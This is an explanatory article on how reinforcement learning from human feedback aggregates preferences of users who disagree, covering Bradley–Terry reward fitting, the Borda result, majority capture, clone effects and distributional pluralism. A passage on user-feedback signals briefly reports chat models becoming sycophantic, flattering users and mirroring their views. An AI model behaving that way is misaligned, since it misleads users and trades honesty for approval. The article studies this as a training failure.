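# Tuning an AI model to users who disagree: what the training converges to, and the designs proposed instead

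## How user feedback becomes a training target

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing writing, after which it can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to help the person typing. A later round of training turns it into an assistant, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they favored more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method is appealing because people find it far easier to recognize good behavior than to write rules for it.

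For many requests, it hardly matters whose judgments these are. If one answer contains working code and the other doesn't, nearly everyone picks the same one. It does matter for disputed questions, where informed people hold opposed views and nobody has established an answer as correct. If the question is whether assisted dying should be legal, some of the people judging will favor an answer that argues for it and others will favor one that argues against it, but the developer still has to train one model on all of their judgments.

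### From judgments to behavior

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which has three steps. In the first step, a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A developer collects many thousands of these choices, called pairwise comparisons.

In the second step the developer fits a reward model, usually another neural network, which gives each answer a single score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

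P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the network until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. With just two answers and plenty of comparisons, if three quarters of the judgments favor A, the gap settles at about 1.1 points, where the formula gives 75%. The network must also score answers that nobody has compared, because the comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a model might write.

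The third step changes the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy, written π, when they think of it as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another (zero when they are identical). The first term pulls the model toward high-scoring answers, and the second keeps it close to π₀. The second term is needed because reward scores can mispredict how real users respond. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that when they trained chat characters for Meta's apps, one version won 70.7% of matchups in the reward model's scoring while real users' engagement fell.

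β sets the optimization strength, and a larger β weakens the penalty relative to the reward. (Many papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so a large β in those papers corresponds to a small one here.) If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores half a point higher. At β = 1 the higher-scoring answer appears 62% of the time, and at β = 10 it appears 99.3% of the time. A small difference in score can therefore make one answer almost certain, and Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization magnifies aggregation errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted.

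Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It is based on the same formula, so the same questions about disagreement apply.

### Raters, users and what each can tell a developer

"Human feedback" can come from raters or users. Developers pay raters to judge answers, usually under written guidelines. Users come to the model for their own purposes, and developers may also train on their reactions. There can be very few raters. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, mention that Peking University built its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with 28 internal annotators.

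*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Meta to learn from users directly. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety that learned from annotators' comparisons. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. Giving the Love reward model a large weight increased Love reactions by 28% in a live test but lowered the helpfulness scores. Optimizing too strongly for hearts could also produce a model that kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

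Nie and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from similar data. They kept trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward, because they could control their quality, and gave users' signals a supporting role. Their users rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to favor long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are most common. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into a similar problem publicly in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names that signal as one likely reason the model had become too eager to please. This fault is related to mirroring, in which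 a model gives each user the view that user appears to hold.

The form of the feedback matters as well as its source. In its simplest version, a comparison records which of two answers a person prefers, but not how strongly, or whether both were fine or both were bad. A numerical rating, say from 1 to 5, records a level for each answer, though one person's 3 may be another's 4. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without showing an alternative, and it comes only from people who bother to click. The same person's feedback can also conflict across formats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite an old finding from psychology in which people choose A over B and then rate B higher.

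In another format, people judge separately whether each answer is acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on locally sensitive matters. Three participants judged three candidate answers for each prompt. In 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. A procedure that keeps only the top answer would have discarded the others. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result in about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore can't establish that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural outlooks, as Chua and colleagues believe. It does show that people can find several answers acceptable when a forced choice would record only one.

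What people want may also depend on conditions that a comparison cannot record. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 2026) read 1,500 free-text responses from 75 countries and found that respondents often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value.

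### Error, taste and opinion

Raters often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, where four raters compared each pair of answers, they found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs, excluding cases where all the raters were nearly indifferent. In HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, the share was 24%. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports a much higher figure of 85.3% from 1,095 participants, but it counts any difference on a 5-point scale as disagreement, including a 3 against a 4.

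Such figures combine three largely unrelated kinds of disagreement. Some is error, as when a rater misses a false statement or clicks the wrong button. Some is taste, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Some is a difference of value or opinion, where two people understand both answers but want different ones because they disagree about the question. In the Malaysian case, Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young people that split 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all races and religions equally.

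The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More raters, or more careful ones, will correct for errors. A setting for short or long answers would address much of the variation in taste. But ten thousand more judgments on assisted dying would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

Taste seems to account for most of the disagreement that researchers have examined. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the response pairs that raters disagreed about and noted the causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors were a cause in 14% and 24%. None of their ten categories covers moral or political opinions on the question itself; the closest is disagreement over when a model should refuse. Both datasets consist largely of everyday requests, so they are weak evidence about how raters divide on disputed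 questions.

A person giving feedback may also have no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research since the 1960s in which many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In one of the rating datasets they examined, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They therefore want developers to check that a judgment is stable before deciding how to combine it with others. That seems right, but it wouldn't settle disagreements on topics such as assisted dying, where many people hold stable views.

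The standard method makes none of these distinctions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF assumes a true reward function that people's judgments reflect "up to noise". The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response only one score. If 70% of judgments favor A over B, it may be that every person leans toward A but wavers, choosing it seven times in ten, or that 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. The pooled data and the fitted scores are the same in both cases, although in the second there was no wavering to average out. Many developers also replace the split with the majority's choice before fitting, which removes the 30% altogether.

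In practice, the scores may not show that raters disagreed about a pair. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that favored one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label made the models less confident in general (from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs in MultiPref), but their confidence still did not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

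The case for treating disagreement as noise is that it often works. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then compared reward models trained only on unanimous pairs with models trained on conflicting labels. All of the trained models predicted unanimous judgments with 71% to 73% accuracy, against 67% for an untrained baseline, which suggests that a model can learn a shared preference even when many labels conflict. Training helped much less on a test set of single, randomly chosen labels (61.5% at best against 59%). Nie and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels, but the experiment doesn't rule out stable, opposed tastes among the annotators, which would produce the same result.

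### Two camps

This small example sets aside disagreements caused by error or taste. A model has 100 users and is asked whether assisted dying should be legal. It can give one of three answers: "For" argues for legalization, "Against" argues against it, and "Both" presents the case for each side. The users rank the answers as follows.

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
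| 55 | For | Both | Against |
| 45 | Against | Both | For |

Every user is sure of this ranking and would give it again tomorrow. All users count equally, and the developer wants the model to match them.

One possible result is majority capture, in which the model gives everyone the answer that the larger camp prefers, here For. Another is a compromise, which might be Both or a hedged answer that states no view fully enough for its holders to recognize it. The model could also learn to answer For to the 55 and Against to the 45, because the prompt x includes the conversation so far, and a user's wording may reveal their camp. The result depends on how the feedback is collected, pooled and optimized. Even fitting a single score builds in a choice about how to pool feedback. Halpern and colleagues show that, with enough data, this method ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule.

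A developer could also choose the result beforehand and design for it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three such designs, and much of the later literature has adopted its names for them. Overton pluralism means the answer presents all the reasonable views on the question. Steerable pluralism means the model answers faithfully from any perspective someone asks or configures it to take. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If the population were these 100 users, measured by their first choices, the model would argue For in 55 conversations out of 100 and Against in the other 45.

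## What one pooled score learns from opposed users

The usual form of RLHF, which aims at none of these three designs, pools everyone's comparisons and gives the reward model no information about who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but doesn't reach the reward model. A user's position on assisted dying is hidden context. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to such pooled comparisons ranks the answers by their Borda counts.

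### The Borda theorem

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his rule for elections in eighteenth-century France. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. If there are two alternatives, and 60% of people prefer the answer to one and 30% prefer it to the other, its count is 0.45.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take one prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. At the best fit, nudging a single score r up or down can't make people's choices any more probable, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For each answer y, that condition works out as

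sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of P(y, z)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The left side adds up the shares that the formula predicts for y against its rivals, and the right side adds up the actual shares. Dividing the right side by the number of rivals gives y's Borda count. The fit therefore reproduces every answer's average result exactly, even where it gets the individual contests wrong.

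A higher count means a higher score. To prove this, we count each answer as its own rival too, which adds a tie worth one half to both sides. Every answer then has the same list of rivals, so the left side for answer y is f(r(y)), where f(t) = sum over all z of σ(t − r(z)). Since f increases with t, an answer with a larger total on the right must have a larger score.

In the two-camp example, the best fit scores For about 0.13 points above Both, and Both about 0.13 points above Against. From these scores, the formula predicts that 53% of users prefer For to Both and 57% prefer For to Against. The true share is 55% in each case, so the first prediction is slightly low and the second slightly high, but their average is correct.

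The theorem assumes that people have made enough comparisons for the shares to be known exactly, and that every pair comes up equally often. If some answers come up more often as opponents, they count for more in the average. The theorem also assumes that the scores settle at finite values, which they may not do if everyone agrees about a pair. A small penalty on large scores, called regularization, solves that problem without changing the result. The most demanding assumption is that fitting can set each answer's score freely. In a real reward model, one network produces all the scores, and changing its parameters to raise one score moves others too.

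Ernst Zermelo derived the equation above in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They all assumed that contest results follow the formula, but the pooled choices of opposed camps don't. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

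### Four solutions of the two-camp example

The table applies the theorem to the 100 users. It shows what a reward model would learn from pairwise comparisons and under three small changes to the setup.

| Setup | For | Both | Against | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | For |
| A thumbs-up for each user's top two answers | 100% × 0.55 = 55% | 100% | 45% | Both |
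| Comparisons, with a slightly worse copy of Against added | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.63 | Against |
| Comparisons, but the 45 rank Both, Against, For | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | Both |

With plain comparisons, the For answer beats each of the other two 55 to 45, so its count is 0.55. The Both answer gets 45% against For and 55% against the Against answer, so its count is the average, 0.50. The Against answer gets 0.45. This is majority capture, and any majority is enough to produce it. When two camps rank the three answers in exactly opposite order, the Both answer always gets 0.50 and the larger camp's favorite gets that camp's share, so a camp of 51% would also win.

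Now suppose the same users see one answer at a time and give a thumbs-up to their top two. All 100 approve of Both, and a reward model trained to predict approval will score the compromise highest. But if they give a thumbs-up only to their favorite, Both gets none and For wins again.

In the third setup, the developer goes back to comparisons but adds a slightly worse-written copy of Against, which everyone ranks just below the original. Against still gets only 45% when it meets For or Both, but it gets 100% against the copy, so its count is (0.45 + 0.45 + 1) / 3 = 0.63. For stays at 0.55 because it gets 55% against each of its three rivals. The minority's answer now has the highest score, although no user's preferences have changed.

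The last setup does change the users' preferences. The 45 still dislike For most, but they'd now rather hear both sides than an argument against. Both beats Against unanimously and still gets 45% against For, so it wins with an average of 0.725 even though 55 of the 100 users prefer For to it. Only 11 of the 45 need to rank Both first for it to lead, with an average of 0.555. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a similar example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins under Borda although three of the five like blue best, a result the paper calls counterintuitive.

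It is debatable whether this is a fault. The answer For is a Condorcet winner, meaning it would win a majority vote against each other option, and many people think such an option should win. But everyone ranks Both first or second, while For is the worst possible answer for 45 people. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. They also report the classic complaint that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones, which in a language model could mean hedged answers. The first setup shows, however, that Borda rewards the compromise only if enough people like it.

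So the users alone don't determine what "matching the users" means. The first three setups have identical users, yet each of the three answers wins once. The differences come from the feedback format and the list of candidate answers, both of which developers mostly choose for practical reasons. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that a training objective can amount to a particular voting rule even if its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

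Halpern and colleagues explain that replacing split judgments with the majority's choice before fitting also changes the ranking rule from Borda to Copeland's. Copeland's rule ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats by majority vote. In all three comparison-based setups, 55 users prefer For to every alternative, so Copeland's rule picks For each time. The trick with the worse copy doesn't work on this rule, but the rule makes majority capture certain here. Because the data no longer record the split, the score gap grows without limit unless regularization or early stopping prevents it.

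According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF respects pairwise majorities, and picks Condorcet winners, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Large datasets often have one label per pair, so the result partly defends RLHF. But one person's judgment is a poor guide to what a population prefers. If users split 55 to 45, a single random judgment will go against the majority 45% of the time. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts, and it will tend to average those single judgments back into vote shares.

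### What happens to strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how a pooled score loses the strength of users' preferences with a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, government aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training on all the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

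Suppose 80 out of 100 students lose one point of value when the answer mentions the grant, while the other 20 gain 50 points each. Mentioning it adds an average of 9.2 points per student. But the comparisons show only that 80% prefer the answer without it, and they would be the same if the 20 gained only half a point each.

Numerical ratings can preserve this information. If people rate each answer and the developer fits the scores by least squares, each score converges to the average rating, because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to a set of values. Suppose all 100 users in the two-camp example rate their first choice 5 and their last choice 1. The For answer averages 3.2 and the Against answer averages 2.8. If everyone rates the Both answer 4, it wins. If everyone rates it 2, the For answer wins. Users rank the answers identically in both cases, so no set of comparisons between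 the three answers could distinguish the two cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of processing comparisons can fix this in general. For example, suppose a population is split into two equal halves, and everyone values answer a at 0. If one half values answer b at 3 and the other at −1, b is worth 1 on average and is the better answer. If the values are instead 1 and −3, b is worth −1 on average and is the worse answer. Exactly half the people prefer b in both cases, so any method that uses only comparisons gets the same data and must give the same ranking, which will be wrong in one of them. Halpern and colleagues add that the problem remains even if each person's choices vary, at least for the Bradley–Terry formula and any other in which the chance of choosing an answer isn't proportional to its lead in value over the other.

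Comparisons can fail even when the majority is right. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and c is worth 2 to everyone. On average a is worth 6, b 2.8 and c 2, and the majority agrees with that order in every pair. Yet b wins under Borda, scoring 0.65 to a's 0.60. (They count each answer's tie with itself, which gives b 0.60 and a 0.57.) Answer b wins because 90% of people prefer it to c while only 60% prefer a to c, and the count ignores how much a's supporters gain.

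Ranking answers by users' comparisons gives the same order as ranking them by average value if users' valuations scatter around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. Variation from slips and passing moods may nearly meet these conditions, but disagreement on disputed questions doesn't, because users' valuations of For and Against vary far more than their valuations of Both.

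Borda does, however, take some account of intensity, and the economist Eric Maskin (2025) defends it for that reason in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He objects to Kenneth Arrow's condition that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two, arguing that it makes it impossible to respond to how strongly people feel. He weakens the condition just enough to allow for intensity and shows that only the Borda count satisfies the weaker version together with several standard conditions. Borda measures intensity by position, so someone who places five options between x and y contributes more to the gap between their scores than someone who ranks x and y next to each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues express the same idea mathematically. In their account, Borda replaces each person's valuation of an answer with its percentile among the answers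 on offer and then averages the percentiles, which compresses extreme valuations without erasing all differences.

When a language model writes the options, an answer's position in a user's ranking is a fragile substitute for how strongly the user feels. In the setup with the worse copy, the 45 users who favor Against rank both the copy and Both between Against and For. Each therefore puts Against three places above For, for a total of 135. The 55 who favor For rank only Both between For and Against, so each puts For two places above Against, for a total of 110. Against wins because the copy makes the minority seem to feel more strongly than the majority, though it carries no information about how anyone feels.

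Ratings have their own weaknesses, since people use the scale differently and can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that averaging would sometimes cater to whichever group holds the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues survey some less drastic changes to how developers ask people about their preferences. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which types of people make up the population and in what proportions. With just one comparison each, a population where nobody cares looks the same as one split evenly into two passionate camps. Asking people to choose the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can help in a similar way.

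### Near-duplicates and unanimous preferences

The worse copy of Against was a contrived case, but near-copies are hard to avoid in practice because the candidate answers usually come from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that when a developer adds an answer almost identical to an existing one, the two receive almost the same score and all other scores stay almost unchanged. Standard reward fitting does not meet this requirement.

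Copies can change the outcome even if everyone considers them equally good. In the earlier case where the 45 rank Both first, Against second and For third, Both wins with a count of 0.725. Suppose the sampling process adds eight paraphrases of For, and users split evenly between any two versions. Each version then ties with the other eight and is also compared with Both and Against, which gives it a count of 0.51. Both gets 45% against each of the nine versions of For, so its count falls to 0.505. For wins because the sampling process produced more copies of it.

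As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Answers in a crowded region share that region's weight. If the nine versions of For share the weight of a single answer, Both wins again. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method's output significantly more than the weighted method's. But the method needs a measure of distance between answers, and somebody has to decide when two answers count as close. Two essays on assisted dying might share most of their wording but reach opposite conclusions.

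The proof also assumes that people divide almost evenly between nearly identical answers. In the earlier example, everyone prefers the original Against to its worse copy, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Splitting one answer's weight equally between the original and the copy leaves Against narrowly in first place.

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a Borda count does at least give the preferred answer a higher score, because that answer does no worse against every third answer and wins the direct contest between the two. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that reward models can fail to do even this when they can't set every score freely. They study linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. In a common design of this kind, a language model supplies the features and developers train only a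 final layer on top.

An invented case with two features, the answer's stance and its clarity, makes the problem visible.

| Answer | Stance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| For | 3 | 1 |
| Middle, revised | 0 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Against | −1 | 1 |

All 100 users like clarity, but the 55 want the stance as high as possible and the 45 want it as low as possible. To every user, a point of stance matters twice as much as a point of clarity. Everyone therefore prefers the revised middle answer to the original. However, a linear reward model fitted to their comparisons gives stance a weight of about +0.07 and clarity a weight of about −0.07, so it scores the revised answer slightly lower than the original.

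The negative weight on clarity comes from the contested comparisons. In these, 55% of users prefer For to Middle and 55% prefer Middle to Against, but For is three times as far from the middle as Against. With a weight on stance alone, the formula would predict a much larger majority in the first comparison than in the second. A negative weight on clarity brings the two predictions closer together, because it lowers the scores of both For and Against relative to Middle. The answers in the unanimous pair differ so little in clarity that predicting the wrong preference between them barely worsens the fit. But the weight also applies to answers that nobody has compared, so training against this reward model would push toward unclear writing.

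The model could have avoided this error, since stance and clarity weights of 2 and 1 would have reproduced the majority's whole ranking, including the unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur with the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar ones. Their construction, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, also relies on two options that everyone ranks the same way but that differ by a vanishingly small amount. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to richer types of reward model.

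The practical importance of these failures is less clear, because complete agreement is rare and the theorems establish only that failures exist, not how often they happen. Still, Halpern and colleagues regard unanimity as a minimum requirement that every standard voting rule meets. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear reward models that violates unanimity and pairwise majorities less often than the Bradley–Terry method, on both artificial and real data. Extending the algorithm to nonlinear reward models and making it efficient for large numbers of answers remain open problems.

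### Detecting disagreement in pooled data

A developer who keeps the standard comparisons can still try to find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for this purpose. Their reward model assigns each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is

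Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the range of values into steps and assigns a probability to each. More data won't necessarily shrink the spread, because it represents differences between people or criteria and not a shortage of evidence.

The first test used artificial data in which the answers were numbers between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An answer above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value therefore rises steadily across the whole range, while the Borda count drops at 0.8, where answers begin to lose half the time. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count closely. The distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the answers above 0.8.

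The larger test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. The reward model wasn't given which question a rater had answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured r², the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they trained on both together. The version with steps gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

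The drop on mixed data is clear in both versions, whereas the ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested barely reflected disagreement. The absolute values are harder to use, because an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. A developer would need a comparable dataset without hidden context as a baseline. The method also can't distinguish opposed opinions from other sources of spread, such as careless raters. It still works from comparisons, and if two answers have the same mean, the formula gives 50% however large the spreads are, so the model can infer disagreement only from the pattern of results across many comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with large spreads and judge the cause themselves.

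### Experiments on pooling

The theorems don't establish how much these choices affect a trained language model. The largest experiment here is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, which collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 American and German participants. Each participant read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different portions or versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

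Different groups had judged the same responses differently. Men found them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. The researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from each group and compared the results:

| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Average difference |
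|---|---|---|
| Women against men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals against conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White against Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small, at 3 to 5 percentage points. In each case, the stricter group's feedback produced the model that scored better. Women found more toxicity in the responses, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. Liberals and White participants saw less emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings showed more of it. Training affected only the quality it targeted. Women's feedback on toxicity, for example, made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

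When members of the same group rated toxicity, their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each group's model was therefore also trained on pooled ratings from people who disagreed.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

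| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses where all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The researchers emphasize that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting, and they take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But part of the advantage may come from the amount of data. Each response had about three ratings, and since raters differed on roughly 85% of responses, the version that required agreement had very little left to train on. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both reduce each response to a single rating. Averaging did better, which fits the view that a majority label discards useful information. Training on all five points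 of the scale also lowered toxicity more, by 0.242 compared with 0.198 when the researchers reduced the ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones.

This is good evidence that how disagreement is handled changes what a model learns, even with the same raters, but it is weaker evidence about disputed questions. The researchers could treat lower toxicity as an improvement whichever group's ratings they used, but there is no similar standard for whether a model should argue for or against assisted dying. They also measured only whether toxicity fell, not whether the answers still reflected the minority's judgments.

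Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested more directly whether pooling serves some groups worse than others. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and generated 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of the held-out judgments correctly, ranging from 40.3% for the worst-predicted group to 56.2% for the best. They then sorted the comparisons into three clusters, without using the true groups, and fitted a separate reward model to each. Accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

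The direction is plausible, but the numbers deserve little weight. The pooled model was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so almost any alternative would have looked like an improvement. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that majorities dominate minorities, but their three groups were the same size, so "majority" and "minority" presumably refer to the clusters. The held-out quarter of the raters supplied only about 240 test comparisons. The simulated raters disagreed only about style, and the experiment trained reward models but did not use either kind of score to train a language model.

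## Matching the population's spread of opinion

Pooling everyone's comparisons produces one ranking of the answers, which favors one camp or the other. Under distributional pluralism, no single answer counts as best, and the model gives each answer as often as the population favors it. In the two-camp example, it would argue For 55% of the time and Against 45%.

The main argument for this design is that it keeps every camp's view among the model's answers. Under majority capture, a popular model that answers the same question a million times would never express a view that nearly half the population holds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that this could reinforce dominant views as people come to rely on language models for information. Matching the population also means the developer doesn't have to decide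 which camp is right. The proportions can matter too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain whose choice between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish may depend on how many customers prefer each.

### Definition and measurement

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition for distributional pluralism as

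P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group that the model should match. The left side is the model's probability of giving the answer and the right side is the people's. Researchers can only estimate the right side. A random sample of 1,000 people, for example, leaves a margin of about three percentage points around a 55/45 split.

The definition concerns what people would say themselves, which may differ from what they want a model to tell them. Someone who opposes assisted dying may still want a chatbot to present both sides. Opinion surveys measure people's own views, while RLHF comparisons measure which responses they prefer from a model, so a model could match one and not the other.

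A common measure of the mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that have no answer in common. A model that always argued For would be 0.52 away from a population split 55 to 45. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions because researchers often compare only average responses, and a population divided between two extremes can have the same average as one that agrees on the middle.

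### Why ordinary training exaggerates the majority

In the two-camp example, if For and Against are the only possible answers and a neutral starting model gives each half the time, the reward model's scores will differ by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. By the formula for the optimal policy, the ratio of For to Against answers is then (0.55/0.45) raised to the power β.

| β | Answers arguing For | Jensen–Shannon distance from the users' split |
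|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.47 |

At β = 1 the policy matches the users' split exactly, because its formula is then the same as the Bradley–Terry formula and turns the score gap back into the original share. Any larger β exaggerates the majority. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose penalties equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. At β = 10, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 100, even the 55/45 split would leave about two Against answers in a billion.

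Lowering β to 1 reproduces the population's split, 55% For, only if the starting model is neutral. If the starting model argues For 80% of the time, the trained policy will do so 83% of the time. If it argues For only 20% of the time, the result is 23%, so the minority's view dominates. Raising β in the second case gives 65% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 20. A value of about 7.9 would produce 55%, but a question with a different split or initial bias would need a different value.

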